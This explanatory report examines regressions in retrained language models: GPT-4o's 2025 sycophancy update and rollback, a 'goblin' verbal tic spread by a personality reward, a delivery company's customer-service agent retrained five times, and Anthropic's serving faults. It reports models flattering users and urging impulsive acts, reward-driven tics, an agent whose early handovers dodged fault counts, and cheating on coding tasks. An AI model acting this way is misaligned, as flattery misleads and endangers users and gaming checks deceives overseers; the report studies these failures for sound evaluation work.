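OpenAI released the ChatGPT models in this section at irregular intervals rather than weekly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the year after its May 2024 launch. For each update, OpenAI started from a pre-trained base model, which had learned only to predict text, and repeated the training that turns such a model into an assistant.

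The two cases are still relevant to scheduled retraining because these candidates also had to pass release tests before replacing the deployed model. Some of their training examples were replies from existing models, so a habit could carry over from one version to the next even though the weights did not.

### A new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily (*sycophancy*). The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential.

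OpenAI first blamed the failure on too much reliance on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its second account, on 2 May, it described a combination of causes. The update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

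An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose training combines two reward signals. A flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary signal, but 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering reply's total advantage is

$$-0.2(1-w)+0.5w=0.7w-0.2$$

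With a weight of 0.1, flattery loses by 0.13. With 0.2 it loses by 0.06, and with 0.3 it wins by 0.01. Starting from 0.1, two changes that each add 0.1 would look safe when tested separately, but together they would make training favor flattery. Reinforcement learning could then make flattery steadily more common, even with so small an advantage.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a test that removed one change at a time. It is therefore unknown how much each change contributed.

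There is, however, good evidence that people reward agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (not the WeChat team). Advice that validated participants made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. A thumbs-up from such a user would teach a model to give more validating advice.

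### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. A model can become too agreeable without doing worse on standard tests. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, in another experiment that Wu and colleagues review. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

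The update also did well in live tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidates and chosen a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test with users. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The live tests were a weak check on the new reward because they also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, it raises both the training reward and the test result. Meta's second reward model had a similar weakness because it learned from the same human choices as the first. Picking the most popular of several candidates makes the problem worse, since that candidate is likely to be one of the more flattering ones.

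OpenAI writes that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting to the release. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

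OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking dangerous help, rather than ordinary users asking for an opinion on a business plan, for example. Testing for flattery was already technically possible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

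### A rollback to a version that also flattered

By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and early usage data to act. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback.

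The restored version, a March update known as GG, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

The sudden failure in April therefore seems to have been the largest step in a longer drift. Measuring flattery against a fixed anchor, such as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, could have revealed the whole change.

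The milder habit may also have done more harm, because it lasted longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the model caused or worsened a crisis. But the reporters describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, while HH was in service for only a few days.

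### New release rules and a score for flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI decided that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or a tester's judgement and the live test looked good. The company also added sycophancy tests, planned a trial phase that users could opt into, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

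OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

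Training used the score, so the score is no longer an independent test. The live results come from real conversations, but the system card doesn't specify whether the same grader judged them.

Other developers now publish comparisons of flattery between versions. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's audit of two 2026 models, which ran about 4,000 automated investigations of each. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60.

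Commercial pressure towards a warmer model continued after GPT-5. Some users found it cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. OpenAI also responded to such complaints by offering a choice of personalities, which it had promised in its first account of the April failure. Training for one of those personalities, "Nerdy", produced the second unwanted habit.

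### Goblins in November and again in March

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check.

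Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rates, which OpenAI does not publish, didn't look especially alarming at the time.

An even bigger rise followed the next spring with GPT-5.4, whose reasoning version dates from 5 March 2026 according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). This time staff compared different settings and found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per reply, Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

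$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

This ratio alone does not show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, which might lead any model to mention goblins. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare replies from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other replies to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the replies that mentioned these creatures.

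That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was. The replies being compared answered the same task, so topic can't explain the difference, but the replies with creatures may also have been livelier in other ways. Adding or removing only the creature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with other features of style, would show whether the word itself raised the reward. Goblins could have become more common even if the reward was for livelier writing, because training raises the probability of every word in a high-scoring reply.

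### Why the goblins were not reward-neutral

One component of the reward favoured the goblins. No failing test or unusual training metric drew attention to them, so they could have been mistaken for reward-neutral drift.

A component can have a strong effect on training and almost none on the average reward. Suppose a goblin metaphor adds 0.2 to the reward for a Nerdy reply, and Nerdy prompts make up 2.5% of the training prompts. If the share of Nerdy replies with such a metaphor rises by 5 percentage points, the average reward across all training rises by only

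$$0.2\times0.05\times0.025=0.00025$$

Nobody would notice an advantage this small on a chart, but it can decide which reply to a prompt scores best, as with TikTok's hedged rewrites. Separate figures for each reward component and each personality can reveal the incentive, particularly if they compare replies with and without a suspected habit.

Tests of mathematics or coding were unlikely to detect the goblins, because mentioning a goblin doesn't make a correct answer wrong. Flattery, by contrast, probably helped GPT-4o's update do well in the live test.

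### How the habit reached other personalities

The Nerdy reward applied only to replies under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common in those replies, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy replies, they might also triple from 0.03% to 0.09% elsewhere. All the personalities use the same weights, so training on one can change the others.

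In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied this kind of spread in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under the others.

Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt gave the model a more unusual character. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, using four habits and 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state under the default prompt. The greater this distance, the more the habit tended to stay with its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona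 that influences all its other characters, so a change to the default spreads widely.

On this theory, a habit from a distinctive personality such as Nerdy should stay mostly within that personality. In one test, goblins were indeed 62 percentage points more common under a "playful mentor" prompt than under other prompts. ChatGPT's goblin mentions were also heavily concentrated in one personality, but a third came from replies without it, because those replies made up 97.5% of the traffic.

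Earlier training can make later habits spread further, which matters for models that are updated many times. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the rest was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training, which means the sycophancy spread more. The effect varied between pairs of habits, but it suggests that a harmless quirk from one update could affect how widely a more serious habit spreads after the next.

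They also tested a way to keep habits learned under one prompt from spreading to others. While the model trains under that prompt, a penalty discourages changes to its replies under the default prompt, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. With this penalty, Llama's goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while those under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%. In a separate test with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% of replies to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain.

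The method needs no list of forbidden words, so it might keep in check a habit that nobody has noticed. But it preserves the model's behaviour at the start of training, including any quirks, so weekly retraining would need a fixed reference.

### How goblins returned through the training data

The habit could also spread through reused replies. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies, some of which OpenAI takes from earlier models. A goblin metaphor that earned a high reward in one model could therefore become an example for the next. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded replies contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and fine-tuning on those replies makes it still more likely.

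A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Removing the faulty reward may not end the habit at once, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose goblins normally appear in 0.1% of replies and half of each version's fine-tuning examples come from the previous version. Each new version first learns the average rate in its examples, and then the reward triples that rate. The table shows the share of replies with goblins if OpenAI removes the reward before version 4. In the last column, OpenAI also filters the reused examples to bring them back to the normal rate.

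| Version | No repair | Reward removed | Reward removed and examples filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 1.05% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 4 | 1.73% | 0.58% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 2.74% | 0.34% | 0.10% |

After the reward is removed, ordinary examples dilute the habit, but version 4 still mentions goblins nearly six times as often as normal. If all the examples came from the previous version, nothing would dilute the habit and its rate would stay at 1.05%.

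GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. In the simple calculation, reused examples alone can't make the rate rise, so GPT-5.5's training may still have included the Nerdy reward, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. Or the selection of fine-tuning examples may have favoured playful replies.

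Meta's chat characters could pass on habits in the same way, because their training examples include selected replies from earlier chat models.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped. This removed the most goblin-prone setting without improving the model itself. The removal would cut mentions by about two-thirds if the former Nerdy users then received ordinary replies. A developer who saw only the chart of live traffic could have mistaken the drop for a successful repair of the weights.

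OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. These measures address both ways the habit could return. However, a word filter can also discard useful examples about real pigeons or fantasy novels.

GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI needed a temporary measure. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the model's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub a few days before explaining it.

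Such an instruction does not change the model's weights. For users who wanted the goblins back, OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction.

### Comparing the two failures

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Obvious within days of the April update, after milder flattery in March | Increased over several models between November 2025 and spring 2026 |
| Early warning | Expert testers' doubts before release | Users' complaints about tone and a researcher's observation |
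| Likely cause | A combination of changes, including the thumbs reward | The Nerdy reward, followed by reuse of model replies |
| Main evaluations | Good, with users preferring the update | No clear sign of a problem |
| First response | A new system prompt and a return to the previous version | Retirement of the Nerdy personality |
| Change to training | A sycophancy score as part of the reward | Removal of the reward and filtering of examples |

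The rollback was quick because the previous version was still available and clearly better in this respect. Rolling back was a less attractive way to remove the goblins. By March 2026, OpenAI would have had to return to a model older than GPT-5.1 to avoid the increase it had measured in November, losing months of other improvements. The next model could also have picked up the habit again from the stored examples.

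The goblins were a fairly harmless regression, but they persisted across models. Retiring the personality that produced most of them did not stop them from increasing in GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept counting them between November and March. A regular count would have made the continued growth easier to see.

### Searching for a known word and finding an unknown habit

Once someone suspects a word, counting it is easy. Suppose "goblin" appears in 1 of every 10,000 replies and that rate then rises by 175%. In samples of 200,000 replies from each version, the expected counts are 20 and 55. The difference is about four times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 19,000 comparisons.

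Someone who doesn't know which word to look for might compare 50,000 words. Two or three of them would show a change this large by chance, so "goblin" would not stand out. Larger samples solve this part of the problem. With a million replies from each version, the difference is nine times its standard error, far more than chance would produce among 50,000 words.

But larger samples also reveal many real changes that don't matter. Word use can change because people ask about new events, a new feature attracts programmers, or a version writes shorter replies and so uses most words less often. Somebody still has to decide which changes are unwanted. In November, one researcher had already narrowed the list to two words, based on experience.

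Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. They propose two measures, which for "goblin" would be

$$I=\frac{\text{replies with ``goblin''}}{\text{all replies}},\qquad U=\frac{\text{replies where ``goblin'' is out of place}}{\text{all replies}}$$

A program can calculate $I$, but $U$ requires someone to judge the context. The frogs in GPT-5.5's training data show why both are useful, since most of them fit their context. Wu and colleagues also advise finding suspicious patterns in one sample and testing them in another. The word whose use rose most in the first sample probably rose partly by chance, so a fresh sample gives a fairer estimate.

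Some habits don't correspond to any particular word. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn with text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, and a word count would have missed it. Flattery is even harder to count, because a phrase like "great idea" is sycophantic only if the idea is bad.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader search at OpenAI that doesn't require a list of known faults. Reasoning models read users' responses and look for signs that ChatGPT has done something wrong. This could have helped with the goblins, since users had complained about the overfamiliar tone before anyone at OpenAI counted mentions of the creatures. Flattery is harder to detect this way, because many people respond to it with thanks.

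## A customer-service agent retrained five times beside an unchanging control

The food-delivery company Keeta also uses language models to find faults in conversations and turns those faults into training data. Its customer-service agent, CARE-31B, handles missing items, late deliveries and refunds in Brazil, Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and four smaller Gulf states. Jiang and colleagues describe five rounds of retraining between July and October 2026. Throughout, GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that Keeta wanted to replace, served the rest of the traffic. They estimate that replacing it completely would cut the cost per service order by about 70%.

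CARE-31B has 31 billion weights and began as the open model Gemma 4. Keeta made the first version, V0, by training Gemma 4 to imitate about 15,000 of GPT-5.4's logged conversations. Each later version, V1 to V5, started from the previous version's weights.

### From a failed conversation to a training example

An outside language model reads CARE-31B's conversations around the clock, without seeing which version wrote the replies, and ranks them by how suspicious they look. The most suspicious conversations get a closer analysis, along with some borderline and some low-ranked ones, so that the search can still find new kinds of failure. An independent reviewer model then checks each analysis against the company's rules.

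Two refund enquiries from Saudi Arabia show why the review matters. In one, a frustrated customer wanted money back for a cancelled order, and the agent showed a card for an order from a different restaurant. The agent was following the rules, although this looked like a mistake. The order system had returned no order number, and the rules then allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order. The reviewer sent back the first analysis and accepted a corrected one that found no fault. In the other conversation, the customer explained that the agent had the wrong restaurant. The agent acknowledged this but presented the old order again, and the reviewer confirmed this as a failure.

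A confirmed failure may not be the model's fault. In the second conversation, Keeta's software had also kept returning the old order's number. Another step is therefore to look for the cause, where possible by replaying the conversation with one component changed. Engineers repair faulty tools and instructions, and only the model's own errors are used for training.

To make a training example, the system cuts the conversation at the agent's first wrong decision. A second outside model proposes the smallest correction to that one reply, using only what the agent could have known at the time. For example, if a tool returned "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the kitchen was still preparing the food, the correction may drop that claim but may not add an order status that became known later. A separate verifier checks that the correction fixes the fault, changes nothing else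 and follows the rules in force on that day. A cap on near-duplicates left just 280 examples in the fifth round.

### Training with a hint

CARE-31B doesn't copy the corrected replies. At the point of the error, it writes a fresh reply. A frozen copy of the same model reads the same conversation plus a hint, which contains the diagnosis and the correction, and computes its own probabilities for each token of the fresh reply. Training moves the learner's probabilities $p$ towards the copy's probabilities $q$. The loss for each token is a shortened Kullback-Leibler divergence over the copy's 32 likeliest choices:

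$$\ell=\max\Big(\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }32} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},\;0\Big)$$

Where the hint makes no difference, $q$ and $p$ start out equal and the loss is zero, so training mostly affects the words that the hint would change.

Jiang and colleagues also trained V4 on the same 280 examples with two more common methods. The model trained to imitate the corrected replies wrote tool calls without stopping. The model trained with direct preference optimization handed customers to a human in its first turn and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Its conversations ended so early that there was little room for mistakes. The inspectors confirmed faults in only 1.88% of them, slightly fewer than for the version Keeta released, so a release gate based on confirmed faults alone would have accepted this model.

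### The simulated test and the live ratings

Each of the 559 cases in the simulated test specifies the state of an order, what the customer wants and knows, and the conditions for passing. A language model plays the customer and a program simulates the order system. In one kind of case, the system shows an order as delivered but the customer never received it. The simulated customer can dispute the delivery only after the agent mentions it, so an agent that answers without looking up the order never reaches the difficult part. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing forbidden and leave the order in the right state, so telling the customer about a refund does not count as issuing it.

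The inspection procedure then reads the test conversations and gives the *Bad Case rate*, the share with a confirmed fault. The release gate averages the two results:

$$S=\tfrac12\big[\text{pass rate}+(100-\text{Bad Case rate})\big]$$

A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version, then go through a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and get a person's approval. The live comparison measures satisfaction, which is the share of customer ratings that are four or five stars.

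| Version | In service (2026) | Pass rate (%) | Bad Case rate (%) | Combined score | Satisfaction minus GPT-5.4's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 Jul – 11 Aug | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 11 – 18 Aug | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 18 – 27 Aug | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 27 Aug – 4 Sept | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 10 – 24 Sept | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
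| V5 | 5 – 15 Oct | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | throughout | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – |

### How much of the change is noise?

A pass rate depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases as a random sample of all those that could have been included. The standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ cases is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

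The standard error of a pass rate measured on 559 cases is 1.9 percentage points when the rate is 70%, but only 1.0 point when it is 94%, near where CARE-31B scores. The difference between two versions scoring near 94% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap should be nearly 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The largest gap in pass rate between any two versions of CARE-31B is smaller than that, at 2.3 points between V0 and V3.

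The Bad Case rate gives clearer results. It fell 4.5 points from V0 to V5, almost four times the standard error. Between consecutive versions, only the last fall, from 4.11% to 1.97%, reaches twice its standard error, and it barely does so.

These calculations don't account for every version being tested on the same cases. Both Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend a paired comparison, which could show whether some of the doubtful differences are real. V3 passed about 13 more cases than V0, but the published totals don't show how many it fixed and how many it broke. If it fixed 13 and broke none, the improvement is almost certainly real. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, V3 would have fixed about 37 cases and broken 24, and the gain would be only 1.7 times its standard error.

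The same version would also score differently on a second run, because both the agent and the simulated customer choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Those agents solved 16% to 64% of their tasks, and scores in that range vary more than they do at 94%. Averaging several runs of each case reduces this noise. Keeta may already do this, since some of its pass rates don't match a whole number of cases (93.12% of 559 is 520.5), though it may instead have left some cases out.

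### What the concurrent control removes

A concurrent control can show that an update was an improvement even though satisfaction fell. Suppose that CARE-31B's satisfaction drops from 70% to 68% after an update, while GPT-5.4's drops from 75% to 71% because storms have delayed deliveries. CARE-31B then trails by three points instead of five.

If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the old and new versions' own contributions to satisfaction, $c$ is the control's, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the effects of everything else in the two periods, the calculation is

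$$\big[(m_1+e_1)-(c+e_1)\big]-\big[(m_0+e_0)-(c+e_0)\big]=m_1-m_0$$

Comparing the retrained agent with the unchanging control beside it cancels the outside effects. Medical trials that add new treatments over time face the same issue. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* warns that using control patients who joined before a treatment was added can bias the comparison, because standard care, the mix of patients or the season may have changed since.

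Outside changes cancel out only if they affect both models equally, which is doubtful for changes to Keeta's own software. Engineers changed the software around the models between versions, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that this didn't affect the difference between the models because each change was applied to both. But the inspections search only CARE-31B's conversations, so the resulting repairs may help CARE-31B more than GPT-5.4. The gap could then narrow without any improvement in CARE-31B's weights. Serving V0 to a few customers in October, with October's software, would have shown how much of the progress came from retraining.

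### Few customers leave ratings

Jiang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.47 for V5's 1.73-point lead over GPT-5.4, meaning that two equally good models would show a difference at least that large 47% of the time. This implies a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval from −3.0 to +6.4. V5 could therefore be three points worse, although they describe the result as parity. If satisfaction is around 70%, that standard error corresponds to roughly 700 ratings per model. Detecting a true difference of 1.7 points 80% of the time would take about 11,000 ratings per model.

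Progress between versions is even harder to measure, because Keeta compared each version with GPT-5.4 rather than with the previous version. Any estimate of the change from one version to the next therefore includes the noise of four averages instead of two. The gap between the agent and GPT-5.4 improved by 6.3 points from V0 to V5, about twice the standard error of that change. This is moderate evidence that customers noticed the difference.

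Customers who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) studied 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods company, of which customers rated about 6%. Satisfaction averaged 3.62 out of 5 in the rated conversations, while a language model's estimate across all the conversations was 2.91. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) found that users of a fundraising platform rated 5.55% of conversations, and 70% of those ratings were the maximum. A concurrent control helps if the same kinds of customers rate both models, but not if a new version leads annoyed customers to give up before the rating screen, which would raise its satisfaction score.

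Some companies also measure an outcome they can observe in every conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new model for the bank Nubank's customer-service agent. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 points, with a margin of error of 0.9. The survey score, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, showed no clear change. However, the first measure can also rise if customers abandon the conversation or can't find a way to reach a person. Keeta also monitors handovers to staff, but only as a secondary signal, because a handover is sometimes the right outcome.

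### Limits of a frozen test

Keeta compiles its test from the current company rules and then freezes it, so the test becomes outdated when the rules change. Keeta then compiles a new one, but its scores can't be compared with those from the old test. A frozen test also becomes less informative as models improve. V5 failed only 33 of the 559 cases, so nearly all the others can show a new failure but no further progress.

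Simulated customers may be easier to serve than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded with 63.6% of real people but with up to 77.8% of simulated users, who tended to volunteer every detail at the start. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Keeta limits what its simulated customers know, which should prevent some of this, but it has not yet measured how closely they resemble real customers.

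An imperfect simulation can still help rank versions. Nearly 15% of Nubank's simulated customers wrote at least 200 words, compared with 0.1% of real ones, but the simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four deployed versions, though it reversed the middle two.

A team can also overfit to a frozen test by using it repeatedly. Keeta keeps the test cases out of training, but it chose V5 as the best of four variants on the same 559 cases, so some of V5's score may be luck. Luck in that choice can't explain most of the fall in the Bad Case rate, because all four variants had 10 to 16 confirmed faults, compared with V4's 23. Differences between the reviews might explain some of the fall, since Keeta did not finalise all the counts in the same way.

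*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gives a reason why one such choice should do little harm. Researchers have reused public benchmarks for years, yet their gains have largely carried over to fresh tests. The paper proposes that this is because little information from the benchmark reaches the final model. Choosing one of four variants passes on at most two bits, though a developer who made hundreds of such choices would have more reason to worry.

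### Did any round make something worse?

V1 did better than V0 in the simulated test but worse with customers, as its satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. If V1 received ratings at the same daily rate as V0, that change is about the size of its standard error and could easily be chance. Keeta kept V1 in service, so the live check can't have required parity with GPT-5.4 at that stage. The gap returned to 4.9 points with V2, but V2 had trained on V1's failures, so the problem might not have disappeared by itself. The Bad Case rate rose slightly with V2, by the equivalent of about two cases, and then fell in every later round.

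The pass rate fell from 95.30% for V3 to 95.17% for V4 and 94.10% for V5, the last version on record. The drop from V4 to V5 is six cases, well within the noise. But all four variants trained from V4 scored below it, between 90.9% and 94.1%, which makes a real loss more plausible. If V4 and the four variants were equally good, V4 would still score highest one time in five.

The release gate accepted V5 because its Bad Case rate fell by twice as much as its pass rate. The pass rate can't keep falling this way for long on the same test, because the combined score may not drop below V5's 96.07. Even a version with no confirmed faults would have to pass at least 92.14% of cases. A new test would remove that floor, since the gate would then compare the candidate only with the deployed version's score on the new cases. Keeta could restore a long-term reference by also running V0 or V3 on the new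 test.

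## Apparent regressions in models that were not retrained

A model's replies and ratings can change even when its weights don't, though Keeta's comparison treats GPT-5.4 as unchanging. The servers that run a model can develop faults, its human raters can become harder to please, and an automatic judge's scoring can change. A developer who retrains every week may then blame the latest update and roll back a good model.

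### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models.

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix released from 4 September |
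| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | 25 August | Share not published; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August | Share not published; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. Users sent to the wrong server once were likely to be sent there again with their next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted in this way while using Anthropic's programming agent. Others saw nothing unusual, so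 users' reports contradicted each other.

The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or an obvious syntax error into code.

The third fault shows how far outputs can change while the weights stay the same. The weights determine a probability for each next token, and separate code then picks one. Suppose that after "2 + 2 =", the probabilities are 97% for "4", 2% for "5" and 1% for "four". If the code drops the most probable token, the answer is "5" two times out of three. The total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the correct one is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

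Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024 on Google's TPU chips. Some operations handled probabilities at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so the most probable token could differ between them. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

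Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The exact method may treat tokens near the cut-off slightly differently, so even the repaired system may not reproduce the earlier output distribution perfectly.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first. These checks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's routine traffic change.

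Averages also barely change when a fault affects few requests. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of test questions, and misrouting lowers this to 70% for the affected requests. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 1.6 percentage points. Detecting that fall 80% of the time would take about 10,000 independent questions before the fault and another 10,000 after it. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as they were originally, the average falls by only 0.08 percentage points, and the before and after tests would each need about four million questions.

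Complaints aren't a reliable warning either. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that they often turn out to be unfounded. The post quotes Anthropic's first notice, which reported 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Opus 4.1 and attributed it to an update to the serving software. More faults came to light later. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

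Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release and began work on tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

Server faults can also bias a live comparison if they affect only one of the models. Keeta used an outside company's model, GPT-5.4, as its control, so a fault in GPT-5.4's servers would have made CARE-31B look better.

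### Changes in the program around the model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces another round of complaints that spring to three changes outside the servers, in the software that prepares requests for the model.

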